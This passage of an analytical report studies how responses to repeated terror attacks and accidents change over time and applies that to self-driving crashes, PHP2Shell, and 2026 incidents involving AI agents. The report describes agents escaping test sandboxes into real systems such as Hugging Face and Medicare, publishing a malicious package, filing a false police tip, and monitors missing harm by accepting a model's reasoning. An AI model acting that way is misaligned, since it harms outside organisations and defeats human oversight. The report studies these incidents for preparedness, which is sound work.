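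The adjusted trend is too imprecise to rule out habituation. Its p-value of 0.44 implies a 95 percent confidence interval from a decline of about 0.011 a year to an increase of 0.005. Over 18 years, the steepest decline in that interval would total about 0.19, which is nearly as large as the average effect.

The second test compared public reactions to two attacks at London Bridge, in 2017 and 2019. Both happened during election campaigns, when tens of thousands of people were using a website that matched their views with those of the parties. Germann, Godefroidt and Mendez compared people who used it in the few days before each attack with people who used it just after. Support for strict security and immigration policies rose by similar amounts both times, although the second attack killed fewer people. This is better evidence against habituation than the trend is, but it covers only two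 attacks and doesn't include spending.

Some evidence suggests that previous experience of terrorism reduces distress after an attack. Spilerman and Stecklov (2008), in *Societal Adjustments to the Threat of Terrorist Attacks*, cite a survey after the 2005 London bombings in which 34 percent of people with no such experience were distressed, compared with 23 percent of those with some. But the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as age, and the people most upset by earlier bombings may have left London.

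### Who comes back

Attacks during the second Palestinian uprising, which began in September 2000, killed people in Israel every month for at least three years. *The role of personal experience in contributing to different patterns of response* (Yechiam, Barron and Erev, 2005) compared how residents and foreign tourists reacted. In October 2000, foreign visitors spent almost 60 percent fewer nights in Israeli hotels, and Israelis about 10 percent fewer. A year later, the number of nights had fallen by 80 percent for foreigners and risen by 20 percent for Israelis.

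However, the September 11 attacks came between those two Octobers and reduced travel around the world, which may account for part of the loss of foreign visitors. They may also have led Israelis to vacation at home instead of flying abroad, which would have filled hotels even if nobody had become used to the attacks in Israel. Lower prices also helped fill hotels, although stays by Israelis kept increasing after January 2001, when the best deals were available.

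Café revenues are a second sign that residents came back. Business fell at first, but revenues rose in 2002 and 2003, even though attacks had not become less frequent. Some customers may have returned out of solidarity. The owner of a Haifa restaurant where a bombing had killed 16 people told the researchers that many people came to support him when he reopened.

In a telephone survey of 152 Haifa residents, 40 percent said they had planned to go to restaurants less often because of the attacks. Of these, 42 percent had changed their minds, after about a month on average, and only one person had changed in the opposite direction. About 35 people, or 23 percent of the sample, had apparently stuck to their plan. The numbers are approximate because respondents were recalling their own behavior.

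Yechiam and his colleagues suspected that going out repeatedly without coming to harm had made residents less cautious. To test this, they had 78 students choose between two gambles that would be played 100 times. The safe one cost 2 agorot (less than half a cent) 99.5 percent of the time and 8 agorot otherwise. The risky one cost 1 agora 99.5 percent of the time and 200 agorot otherwise. The students knew these odds, and the average loss was nearly the same for both gambles, 2.03 agorot for the safe one and 2.00 for the risky one.

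Students who saw the result after each choice took the risky gamble 69 percent of the time. Those who had to divide up all 100 plays in advance chose it for 42 percent. Among those who saw each result, risky choices increased from 58 percent in the first half to 67 percent in the second. (These two figures average 62.5 percent, so they don't fit with the overall 69 percent.)

Someone who takes the risky gamble 100 times has a 61 percent chance of never suffering the large loss. Most students therefore became bolder without learning anything new about the odds. But the difference between the groups was only just significant, in a test that counted only differences in the predicted direction. Becoming bolder also made sense, because the risky gamble lost slightly less on average.

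Experience with rockets seems to have a similar effect. *Does moving from war zone change emotions and risk perceptions* reports on students at an Israeli college within range of rocket fire. Students whose homes were out of range, and who had less experience of attacks, were more likely to take precautions on campus than those whose homes were also within range.

Regular customers may react less than occasional ones even after a single attack. *Fear and the response to terrorism* (Becker and Rubinstein, 2011) found that only occasional users of Israeli buses and cafés used them less after attacks. An earlier draft (Becker and Rubinstein, 2004) found that a suicide bombing on a bus reduced the number of passengers by about 20 percent over the next month, while taxi use rose. Attacks also made drivers less likely to take jobs driving buses, but did not make existing bus drivers quit.

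Becker and Rubinstein's explanation is that people can learn to control fear, but this takes effort and is worthwhile only for those who use the bus or café often. Frequent riders may instead have had no other way to get to work, though the comparison adjusts for income, age and education, which should remove some of that difference between frequent and occasional riders. The draft also cites the French "mad cow" crisis of 1996, when people who ate a lot of beef kept eating it while moderate consumers cut back sharply.

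If occasional customers leave for good after each attack, a business's customers can seem to be getting used to the attacks when none of them are. Suppose a bus route has 100 riders, 40 of them occasional, and each attack drives away half of the occasional riders who remain. The route loses 20 of its 100 riders after the first attack and 10 of the remaining 80 after the second. The loss falls from 20 percent to 12.5 percent, although the remaining riders are as nervous as before.

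Reduced news coverage can also look like habituation. Becker and Rubinstein found that suicide bombings had a large effect when ordinary news days followed, but almost none when a holiday or weekend followed, especially among less educated families and occasional users. If editors give the tenth attack less space than the first, people may react less because they hear less about it, and they could still react strongly to an attack that received full coverage.

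Comparisons between cities are harder to interpret. *Estimating behavioral changes for transportation modes after terrorist attacks*, in the collection by von Winterfeldt and Prager (2010), reports that journeys on the London Underground fell by an average of 10 percent over the 20 weeks after the 2005 bombings. Madrid's metro and buses lost passengers only on the day of the 2004 train bombings. The report suggests that Spain reacted mildly because of its long history of terrorism, but London had one too. The Madrid comparison also omits the suburban trains that were attacked, because no passenger data was available for them.

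A recovery in an industry's sales is also weak evidence that people react less to repeated incidents. *Estimating the Effect of Atrocious Events on the Flow of Tourists*, which covers Israel from 1966 to 1996, found that long-term growth in tourism far outweighed the disturbances from wars and attacks. Tourism could grow for 30 years even if each attack frightened away as many visitors as the last, as long as more people worldwide could afford to travel.

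### Reacting faster

Drivers in Israel were still reacting to attacks after several years of violence. In *Societal responses to continued endemic terror*, Stecklov and Goldstein (2010) used traffic volumes and fatal accident rates from 2001 to 2004 to test whether reactions weakened or strengthened with repeated attacks. They estimated the effect separately for each day after an attack. In earlier work, they had found that road deaths rose three days after an attack, a delay they could not fully explain.

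The later study confirmed the earlier findings, except that the reaction seemed to come sooner. Stecklov and Goldstein suggest that people had gradually learned shared norms for how to behave after an attack, and point out that the quicker reaction is not naturally a sign of either habituation or sensitization. Traffic data can't show whether drivers had also become less afraid.

Public agencies in Israel learned routines too. Spilerman and Stecklov describe crews who sweep the street and replace broken windows within hours of an attack on a shop. The agency that compensates victims opens hotlines and sends staff to hospitals and bereaved families. These routines help people return to normal life, but they require staff who can drop their usual work at any time.

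In a survey of 800 Israeli households, people reported taking more taxis instead of buses, sitting near the exit when they did take a bus, and choosing shops with guards. Taxis and guards cost money, so people can keep paying for part of the response after life looks normal again. Even when café revenues rise, for example, some of that money may pay for guards.

### Four pairs of events

On January 25, 1982, less than three years after the Three Mile Island accident, a steam generator tube burst at the Ginna nuclear plant near Rochester, New York, and a small amount of radioactive steam escaped. The plant was running again within about four months. After the Three Mile Island accident, about 144,000 people left the surrounding area, and even the undamaged reactor next to the one that melted stayed closed until 1985.

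Ginna drew a much smaller response than Three Mile Island, but it was also a much smaller accident. Its core was not damaged, and steam generator tubes had burst at other plants before. The accident could also do less damage to the industry, because American utilities had ordered no new reactors since 1978. Officials were better prepared because regulators had required better emergency planning after Three Mile Island. Habituation may have played some part, but these differences could explain the smaller response without it.

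Poisoned mail sent after the anthrax letters is a closer match. In February 2004, staff found ricin, a poison made from castor beans, in the mailroom of Senator Bill Frist. Officials closed three Senate office buildings and reopened them within about a week, whereas the Hart Building had stayed closed for three months after the 2001 anthrax letters. But ricin was easier to deal with, because it is a toxin rather than a living organism, it spreads through the air much less easily than the anthrax powder did, and nobody fell ill.

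In April 2013, someone mailed a letter containing ricin to Senator Roger Wicker. Workers found it at an off-site mail center before it reached the Capitol. The center was part of the screening that Congress had adopted after the anthrax letters. The immediate response to the ricin was small partly because the government was already paying for this screening.

Officials had learned from a single real case how dangerous it could be to wait, so when they suspected anthrax itself, they kept acting on early test results, as the Postal Service had done in 2003. In March 2005, they closed mail facilities and offered antibiotics to hundreds of workers after an apparent detection in mail for the Pentagon, although later tests found no anthrax. Emergency crews also kept responding for years to hoax letters containing harmless powder.

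In Japan, the second sarin attack drew the larger response. On June 27, 1994, members of Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in a residential area of Matsumoto, a city northwest of Tokyo. Seven people died soon afterward, and hundreds became ill. The police focused on a local resident who had himself been poisoned. After the Tokyo attack nine months later, about 2,500 officers raided the cult's premises within two days, and parliament passed a law against sarin within about a month.

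This isn't clear evidence of sensitization, because the Tokyo attack was larger, took place in the capital and affected thousands more people. The police also knew far more by then. They had found chemical traces of sarin near the cult's compound in late 1994 and were already preparing a raid. A doctor who had treated victims in Matsumoto recognized the symptoms on television and called hospitals in Tokyo to warn them. Learning of this kind can make a second response faster.

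However, von Winterfeldt and Prager found no significant fall in subway passengers after the Tokyo attack. They suggest this was because commuters had few alternatives, the sarin did not damage the tracks, and the Kobe earthquake had killed more than 6,000 people two months earlier. They call the attack "unprecedented", which overlooks the earlier attack in Matsumoto. The government's response therefore grew while commuters hardly reacted, and neither habituation nor sensitization is needed to explain this.

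Nuclear policy after Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 differed even between neighboring countries. Italy voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum and closed its last reactors by 1990. In June 2011, about 94 percent of Italians who voted rejected the government's plan to build new ones. France kept its nuclear industry after both accidents. Japan kept building reactors after Chernobyl but had shut down all its reactors by May 2012. It ran two again from July 2012 to September 2013 and restarted no others until 2015.

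Germany responded more strongly to Fukushima than it had to Chernobyl. New German reactors were still starting up in the late 1980s, but days after the Fukushima accident began, the government ordered its oldest reactors to shut down. Within months, parliament voted to close the rest by 2022, though the last three stayed open until April 2023. In 2002, an earlier government had passed a law to phase out nuclear power, and a later one had extended the reactors' lives only a few months before the accident. The government could move quickly because it had a plan to return to, as the United States did with air traffic control in the 1950s.

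Fukushima was also stronger evidence than Chernobyl about the safety of German reactors, even though Chernobyl had released far more radiation and contaminated parts of Germany. After Chernobyl, Western governments could say that the reactor was a Soviet design with serious flaws and no proper containment building. The Fukushima reactors were of an American design, in a rich country with experienced engineers. By 2011, Germany also had more wind and solar power, which made closing reactors easier to imagine.

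### From attacks to accidents

The clearest evidence that responses weaken when attacks recur is about avoidance among residents who keep using buses, cafés and hotels. Fear usually fades within weeks of a small attack, but there is little evidence that it starts lower after the next one. Governments often respond faster or more strongly to a later event, and they rarely remove the measures they added after the first.

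Most of this evidence comes from terrorism, where attacks can be far more frequent than major industrial accidents. Israel had 135 fatal attacks from 2000 to 2005, about one every 16 days. Residents had many chances to see an attack in the news, go out the next day and come home safely. No country has had serious reactor accidents often enough for its people to learn this way.

People also learn less from experience about the danger of contamination. A café customer knows by the time they get home that nobody bombed the café. A person who eats fish from contaminated water may feel fine for years and still develop cancer later, so a hundred uneventful meals are weak evidence that the fish is safe. Habituation to such a product is erosive if customers return only because nobody has fallen ill yet, and adaptive if they return because tests have found the product to be clean.

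Other differences should make it easier to recover from accidents than from attacks. Spilerman and Stecklov point out that a terrorist can change targets and methods in response to new security, so each precaution gives only limited reassurance. A leaking valve can't adapt, so once investigators have found the fault and the owners have repaired it across the industry, people have a reason to relax that they would not have after a bombing.

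A second accident from the same fault would mean that nobody had fixed the fault or that the fix had failed. People might reasonably be angrier than after the first, even if the second did less damage. Customers who returned to a bombed restaurant out of sympathy for its owner may have less sympathy for a company that has twice poisoned its neighbors.

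## What AI incidents have cost so far

Self-driving cars have the longest public record of accidents involving AI, and two companies whose cars hit pedestrians later left the business. The costs of more recent incidents are harder to find, because they fell mostly on AI companies and website owners who have published very little about them.

### Uber in Tempe, Cruise in San Francisco

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian known to have died in a crash with a self-driving car. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. The employee who was supposed to take over in an emergency had been looking at her phone.

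Uber stopped its road tests in the United States and Canada immediately after the crash. Eight days later, Arizona's governor suspended Uber's permission to test there, and Uber let its California permit lapse. In May it closed the Arizona operation and laid off about 300 people. It resumed road tests in Pittsburgh nine months after the crash, on a much smaller scale.

The total cost of this response is not public. Uber spent $457 million in 2018 on self-driving cars and other experimental technology. If the nine months without road tests wasted a quarter of the money spent in that time, the loss was about $86 million. The response ratio would then be about 6 using the 2025 American value of a life, or about 9 using the 2012 value.

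The crash delayed Uber's self-driving program but probably didn't end it, so Uber's later withdrawal is probably not part of the cost of the crash. In April 2019, a year after Herzberg's death, Toyota and other investors agreed to put $1 billion into the self-driving unit, at a valuation of $7.25 billion. Uber handed the unit to a startup called Aurora in December 2020 and invested $400 million in Aurora. By then the pandemic had severely damaged Uber's main business, and the company was getting rid of units that lost money.

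On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented information about them. Cruise then stopped driverless service nationwide and recalled the software in 950 cars. The chief executive resigned, and the company laid off about a quarter of its staff.

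The Department of Transportation values a severe injury at 26.6 percent of the value of a life, or $3.8 million using the 2025 figure. General Motors recorded charges of roughly $500 million for late 2023 that it attributed to Cruise's pause, about 130 times the value of the injury. Excluding the human driver's share of the injury would make the ratio higher. Cruise also paid about $2.1 million in fines to state and federal authorities, all for failing to disclose information to them. If Cruise had handed over the whole video on the first day, it might have kept its permits and GM might have avoided much of the $500 million in charges.

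General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. The company had spent most of that money before the crash, so it isn't a cost of the response. GM said it stopped because of growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

Public fear seems to have mattered less than regulators did. In surveys by the American Automobile Association, the share of drivers afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car rose from 63 percent in late 2017 to 73 percent in April 2018. Uber's crash may not be the only cause of the rise, because a driver using Tesla's Autopilot also died that March. The response to the Cruise injury was very large, but the share of drivers who were afraid nationwide did not rise after it. It was 68 percent in early 2023, before the injury, and 66 percent in early 2024.

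In January 2026 a robotaxi operated by Waymo, Cruise's former rival, hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Federal regulators opened an investigation, but Waymo kept operating. This may be because people had become used to robotaxis. It may also be because the injury was much less serious than in Cruise's crash, Waymo reported the crash to regulators itself, and its cars had already driven more than 100 million miles without a driver, so one more crash should change the estimated risk very little.

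### Agents that entered real systems

Most AI incidents that drew large responses in 2026 involved agents, AI models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. AI companies test whether agents can break into computer systems, usually on a made-up company's closed network. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from such a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models.

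Anthropic, a rival company, then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and described the results in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In six runs, its Claude models had entered the systems of three real organizations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In the most serious case, they reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems before it was removed about an hour later. The two organizations Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed anything.

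None of the organizations has published its losses. The direct harm was probably modest, since much of the cost of a break-in comes from responding to it by investigating and replacing passwords.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar incident in July. Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports 19 unsanctioned actions by models from Anthropic and OpenAI, some of them aimed at real people. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it had deliberately given the agents open internet access and turned off some safety filters. The institute knew of no real-world harm, but according to Cyber Daily it had not anticipated conduct this severe.

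In the least harmful case, a small Claude model submitted a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the tip was marked as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026) reported on the case after Anthropic disclosed it. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable". As with Cruise, the authorities objected to how late they heard about the incident, though nobody has accused Anthropic of hiding this one.

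The false tip was one of several unintended actions that Anthropic disclosed on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. The actions took place on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

### Searches, pauses and monitoring

Anthropic's first review had missed some test runs. Staff found a fourth incident, from January 2026, while collecting records for METR, an outside evaluation group. The company then searched about 481 million records of model activity. Anthropic reported in September that a first scan flagged 9.2 million records for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents, which involved seven runs, and nothing else as serious.

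That is one run in every 69 million records, compared with one contaminated person in every 450 screened in Goiânia. But scanning a record takes far less effort than crossing a city and standing in line. If each of Claude's 9.2 million reviews cost ten cents, the total would be $920,000, though Anthropic has not published the real figure. The search found nothing new, but it was useful because the first review had missed an incident, so nobody could be sure there were only four. Nobody can be certain even now, since automated reviewers make mistakes. In a later test, some of Anthropic's new monitors missed the malicious package because they accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real.

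OpenAI's response was more disruptive. In August it announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold after that, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that many other jobs had to wait until the company could move them to more secure systems. Then a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. OpenAI now trains those models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

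The cost of the pauses is not public either. If each one idled 100,000 AI chips that rent for $2 an hour, the two weeks in the summer would have cost $67 million and the 11 days in September $53 million. The loss was smaller if OpenAI used the chips for other work, and larger if it lost customers because of the delay.

The closest thing to a published cost is a figure for OpenAI's expanded monitoring, which SmarterX reports will use roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the models it watches. OpenAI does not plan to pass this cost directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. If running the watched models costs $1 billion a year, monitoring would add $200 million and would have to prevent harm equal to about 14 deaths a year to justify that expense.

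The monitors were introduced after incidents that killed nobody, but like the radar bought after the Grand Canyon collision, they are meant to prevent something worse than what has already happened. Whether they are worth the money depends on how likely a much more harmful incident is, which is hard to estimate from the costs so far.

### PHP2Shell

About 70 percent of websites run on PHP, a programming language. On October 21, 2026, its maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker take control of a web server without logging in. The flaws were more than a decade old. MoveTheNeedle.news' *PHP security flaws force a global reckoning over website shutdowns* (2026) reports that early signs of one flaw had appeared in 2024, but nobody had shown that it could be used in an attack. Researchers at Calif, a security company, showed that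 it could in 2026 with the help of OpenAI's models, and another company, Wiz, found both flaws independently.

PHP2Shell is an AI incident only in a loose sense, since AI found the flaws but people had written the faulty code. Eadicicco and Ziady (2026) still presented it as an AI story in *Websites shut down globally after AI finds flaw*. Without AI, researchers might have found the flaws later, or criminals might have found them first. So AI may have only brought forward some of the response cost.

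Details of two PHP vulnerabilities leaked on October 20, so the maintainers released the fixes a day earlier than planned, and website owners had to decide whether to stay online. Dozens of government agencies issued warnings, according to *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities* (Greig, 2026). The Dutch government shut down DigiD, which citizens use to log in to public services, and banks and airlines in Japan also took services offline. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily limited access to their sites, according to *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026).

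Cloudflare, which protects websites, had counted millions of attempted attacks by October 22. But SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no public report of a successful attack on a real victim as of October 26. The confirmed break-ins were on decoy servers that one researcher had made easy to attack. Two security companies, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos, had reported successful attacks and then withdrawn the reports.

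What happened after October 26 is less clear. The headline of Ferreira (2026), *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, published on November 4, describes a new form of the attack that "ravages servers". On the same day, Hinton (2026), in *PHP2Shell Claims Haven't Arrived. Coalition Says That's The Calm Before The Storm*, reported that few insurance claims had come in. Both reports can be right, because companies usually claim for stolen data or a ransom demand, which can come weeks after the break-in.

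#### Did the response prevent a disaster?

Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, wrote that a wave of mass hacks had largely been averted. Sanabria, a security analyst, attributed more of this to luck, because the flaws turned out to be very hard to exploit.

The evidence on patching suggests that luck, more than patching, kept servers safe, at least for the first week. Hinton cites a finding that only about a third of identifiable PHP installations were running versions covered by the regular fixes, though the maintainers also published minimal patches for some older versions. He also reports that the median company rated by Moody's takes 87 days to fix half of the flaws that attackers are known to be using. Millions of servers must therefore have still been vulnerable on October 26. They were protected mostly because servers shuffle where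 programs sit in memory and run so many different versions of PHP that an attack built for one often fails on another. The shutdowns may still have protected important targets such as DigiD, where a single break-in could have been very costly.

There is no public total for the cost of the shutdowns or the emergency repairs. Most of it was probably staff time spread over a huge number of organizations, so there will never be a single bill. If a million organizations each spent three hours on the work at $50 an hour, the labor cost $150 million. In *Insurance industry fears potential impacts from PHP2Shell*, Jones (2026) reported fears that an attack on many companies at once could lead to billions of dollars in claims. At $150 million, the labor would have paid for itself if it lowered the chance of a $5 billion attack by at least three percentage points.

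The repairs were needed anyway, so the dispute is about taking sites offline. On October 21, doing so was a reasonable precaution for a site with sensitive data. One researcher warned that with AI, attacks might come instantly and on a large scale (Stanciuc, 2026, *Governments across Europe take sites offline over PHP security flaws*). German officials had planned for attackers to move much faster than they did (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). MoveTheNeedle.news took its own site down that afternoon and restored it after installing the update. A shutdown like that passes the test that the security budget after September 11 failed, because it ended once it was no longer needed.

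The case for a shutdown was weaker two days later. *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability* (Greig, 2026) found that dozens of experts thought mass attacks unlikely, because most of the available attack code worked only in ideal conditions. But the question was still unsettled on December 3, when Irei asked whether the industry had overreacted. At least one security company, Trail of Bits, said it had built an attack that worked against ordinary servers. It kept the code private, but a criminal could have built a similar attack.

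### What the incidents caused

Several of the responses in the second half of 2026 came soon after an incident, but the evidence that an incident caused them varies widely.

| Response | When | Evidence of a link |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic reviews its tests and stops cybersecurity evaluations | July 23 | Anthropic says OpenAI's disclosure prompted the review |
| OpenAI pauses some training | Announced August 18 | Strong, but the company also had new evidence about an unreleased model |
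| OpenAI pauses its most capable models | September 20 | OpenAI cites a model's unplanned internet access |
| White House accord with AI companies | September 29 | Timing only |
| Anthropic suspends live internet access in internal evaluations | October | Announced with the actions on real websites |
| European Commission prepares formal investigations | December | Strong, but the powers come from an older law |

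OpenAI's August pause is the hardest company decision to classify, because OpenAI might have paused some training even if its other models had never escaped from a test. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) had reported on August 7 that the company was slowing work on Astra, an unreleased model, because of how good it might be at hacking. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face break-in.

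Anthropic did not pause its training in August. It argued that its safeguards already prevented the kind of behavior that would call for a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two companies with similar incidents thus responded very differently, so the size of a response depends on who is responding as well as on the harm.

The accord of September 29 is a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump. It came ten weeks after the Hugging Face disclosure, and the incidents may well have made companies more willing to sign. But it covers AI in general, and governments had been negotiating voluntary commitments with AI companies since at least 2023. Counting its cost as a cost of the incidents would repeat the mistake of attributing the entire cost of Project BioShield to the anthrax letters.

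The European investigations are more clearly connected to AI incidents. Reuters (December 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both had disclosed that their agents had entered other organizations' systems. The Commission did not need a new law, because its powers over models like theirs under the EU's AI Act had taken effect on August 2. Like compensation, any fine would be a transfer rather than a new cost.

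### Did responses weaken as the incidents continued?

If anything, company responses grew. In July, Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity evaluations after Claude broke into three organizations. In October, it removed live internet access from all internal evaluations after actions whose impact it called minimal. OpenAI paused part of its training after the break-in at Hugging Face. It then paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models after one model gained limited internet access.

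This looks like sensitization, but the companies had also learned more about what the incidents meant. On July 30 Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (making models behave as intended). By September it had instead concluded that the models had been reckless and had dismissed evidence that their targets were real. When Anthropic recreated one of the situations, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time.

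The change made the original incidents more worrying, though it involved no further harm. Closing an open connection would be enough if that were the only problem, but if the models were willing to attack targets that might be real, the same problem could appear anywhere an agent has internet access, and a much wider restriction makes sense. The models were also becoming more capable, which gave OpenAI a reason to react more strongly to a smaller lapse in September.

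The sequence is also a poor test of habituation because people did not hear about the incidents in the order they happened. The incident that Anthropic disclosed in September dated from January. The false tip in Philadelphia happened in July but became public in October. OpenAI's disclosure prompted other companies to look for incidents, and that single search produced much of what looked like a run of new accidents. Anthropic's four incidents also involved the same kind of mistake, in tests built by the same supplier. Like the three damaged reactors at Fukushima, they should not count as independent accidents.

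Some commentators reacted with less alarm. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* asked whether the second disclosure was a real worry or marketing, and one of the firm's analysts joked that Anthropic was boasting of having broken into more companies than OpenAI. They were skeptical of the company's motives, which is different from getting used to the danger.

PHP2Shell also offers a small test of whether people tire of warnings. Two days after the emergency fixes, the maintainers announced another flaw that could let attackers run code on a server. The Hacker News' *PHP Warns of Another Unpatched RCE Risk* (2026) reports that the maintainers issued no emergency fix and advised users to turn off one feature. But the new flaw affected only sites with an unusual setup, so a calmer response was justified whether or not anyone was tired of warnings.

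No survey seems to have measured public fear just before and just after any of these incidents. General polls on AI can't show whether an incident raised fear. The Pew Research Center found that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in 2025, up from 37 percent in 2021, so a high figure in late 2026 could be a continuation of that trend. Researchers would need a monthly survey already running when the next incident happens, like those used to study terrorist attacks in Britain.

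## How AI incident plans can budget for fear-driven demand

No AI company or government seems to have published how many people asked whether the incidents of 2026 had affected them, though at least one incident gave a whole country reason to ask. In June an OpenAI agent broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent reached both public and non-public files. *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026) quotes the prime minister as saying that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage".

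Medicare covers nearly all of Australia's roughly 28 million people. If 2 percent of them had phoned about the break-in, which may not have exposed anyone's records, answering the calls at $20 each would have cost about $11 million.

### What existing plans cover

Published plans for AI incidents mostly deal with the AI system and the officials responsible for it. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report from the think tank RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) consider cases in which people can no longer adequately restrain an AI that acts by itself. They found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. Their main recommendations are about detecting, escalating and containing these incidents. They want channels for AI company employees to report problems, but the report's summary doesn't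 mention answering worried members of the public.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) lists measures for each of the four phases in China's emergency law: prevention, early warning, response and recovery. In the response phase, a company would fix the problem, restrict or suspend the model, and report the incident to regulators, the public or both. A public announcement prompts questions, but the list assigns nobody to answer them. Zhang and colleagues say they are more interested in preventing emergencies than in responding to them, which partly explains the omission.

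The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarizes a December 2025 meeting of 36 experts in London. It found that many organizations have never tested their response plans. It also urges members of the public to report harms and to ask companies and governments about past incidents. That would add to the requests they receive, but the paper's recommendations on response capacity cover plans, drills and emergency powers, not staff to answer those requests.

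*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) proposes a government hotline staffed by experts on AI and national security. Worried users would presumably call it too, so it would need people to screen calls before they reached the experts, as the CDC's hotline did during the anthrax attacks.

Some plans provide for people who were affected. The Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics' *AI Incident Response Playbook Template* makes one official responsible for working out whom an agency must notify and for approving messages to people whose data was involved. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, comes closest to setting a budget rule. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that companies must give the people who manage severe risks enough staff, money, information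 and computing power. A company could fund a helpline under this rule, but the rule doesn't require one.

### Who has to be told, and how soon

AI incident reports required by law go to regulators. The deadlines below come from Zhang and colleagues and from Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026).

| Place | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
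| New York | 72 hours | Starts January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois | 72 hours | Starts at the beginning of 2027 |
| European Union | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for serious cybersecurity breaches | In force |

Fischer and Presta judge that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the American states' definition of a reportable incident. In Europe, OpenAI reported the break-in at Hugging Face, but people disagree about whether it had to. Fischer and Presta think the law is unclear, while Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

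A company can meet all these deadlines without telling its users anything, but regulators may publish what they learn and reports can leak, so it should have its answers for the public ready by the time it files. OpenAI was not ready in Australia. Fischer and Presta write that it waited a month after discovering the Medicare breach and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologized and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation.

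### What people would ask for

After an AI incident, users would want to know whether the system had leaked, changed or deleted anything of theirs. Businesses would search their own records and might suspend the model while they did. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises them to find out which users and sessions were involved, which documents the AI opened, and whether it sent data outside the organization. If 5,000 business customers each spent 40 hours on this at $60 an hour, the searches would cost them $12 million, even if they found nothing wrong. That cost wouldn't appear in the AI company's budget, although the company could prevent much of it by quickly publishing an accurate list of affected accounts.

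Regulators would also ask questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the European Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the matter as the first test of how the EU enforces its AI rules. The same engineers may have to answer these questions, although they aren't strictly fear-driven demand, because a regulator isn't asking whether it was affected itself. If 30 regulators each required 200 hours of work at $100 an hour, answering them would cost $600,000.

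Many people would call someone other than the AI company. An Australian worried about Medicare would probably phone Medicare, and a customer worried about a payment would phone the bank. A plan should therefore specify who will reimburse the organizations that take these calls.

### Pricing the requests

A budget for users' requests needs three estimates: the number of people who may think they were affected (*N*), the share of them who make a request (*s*), and the cost of answering one request (*c*). The total is *N* × *s* × *c*, plus the cost of having enough staff for the busiest day.

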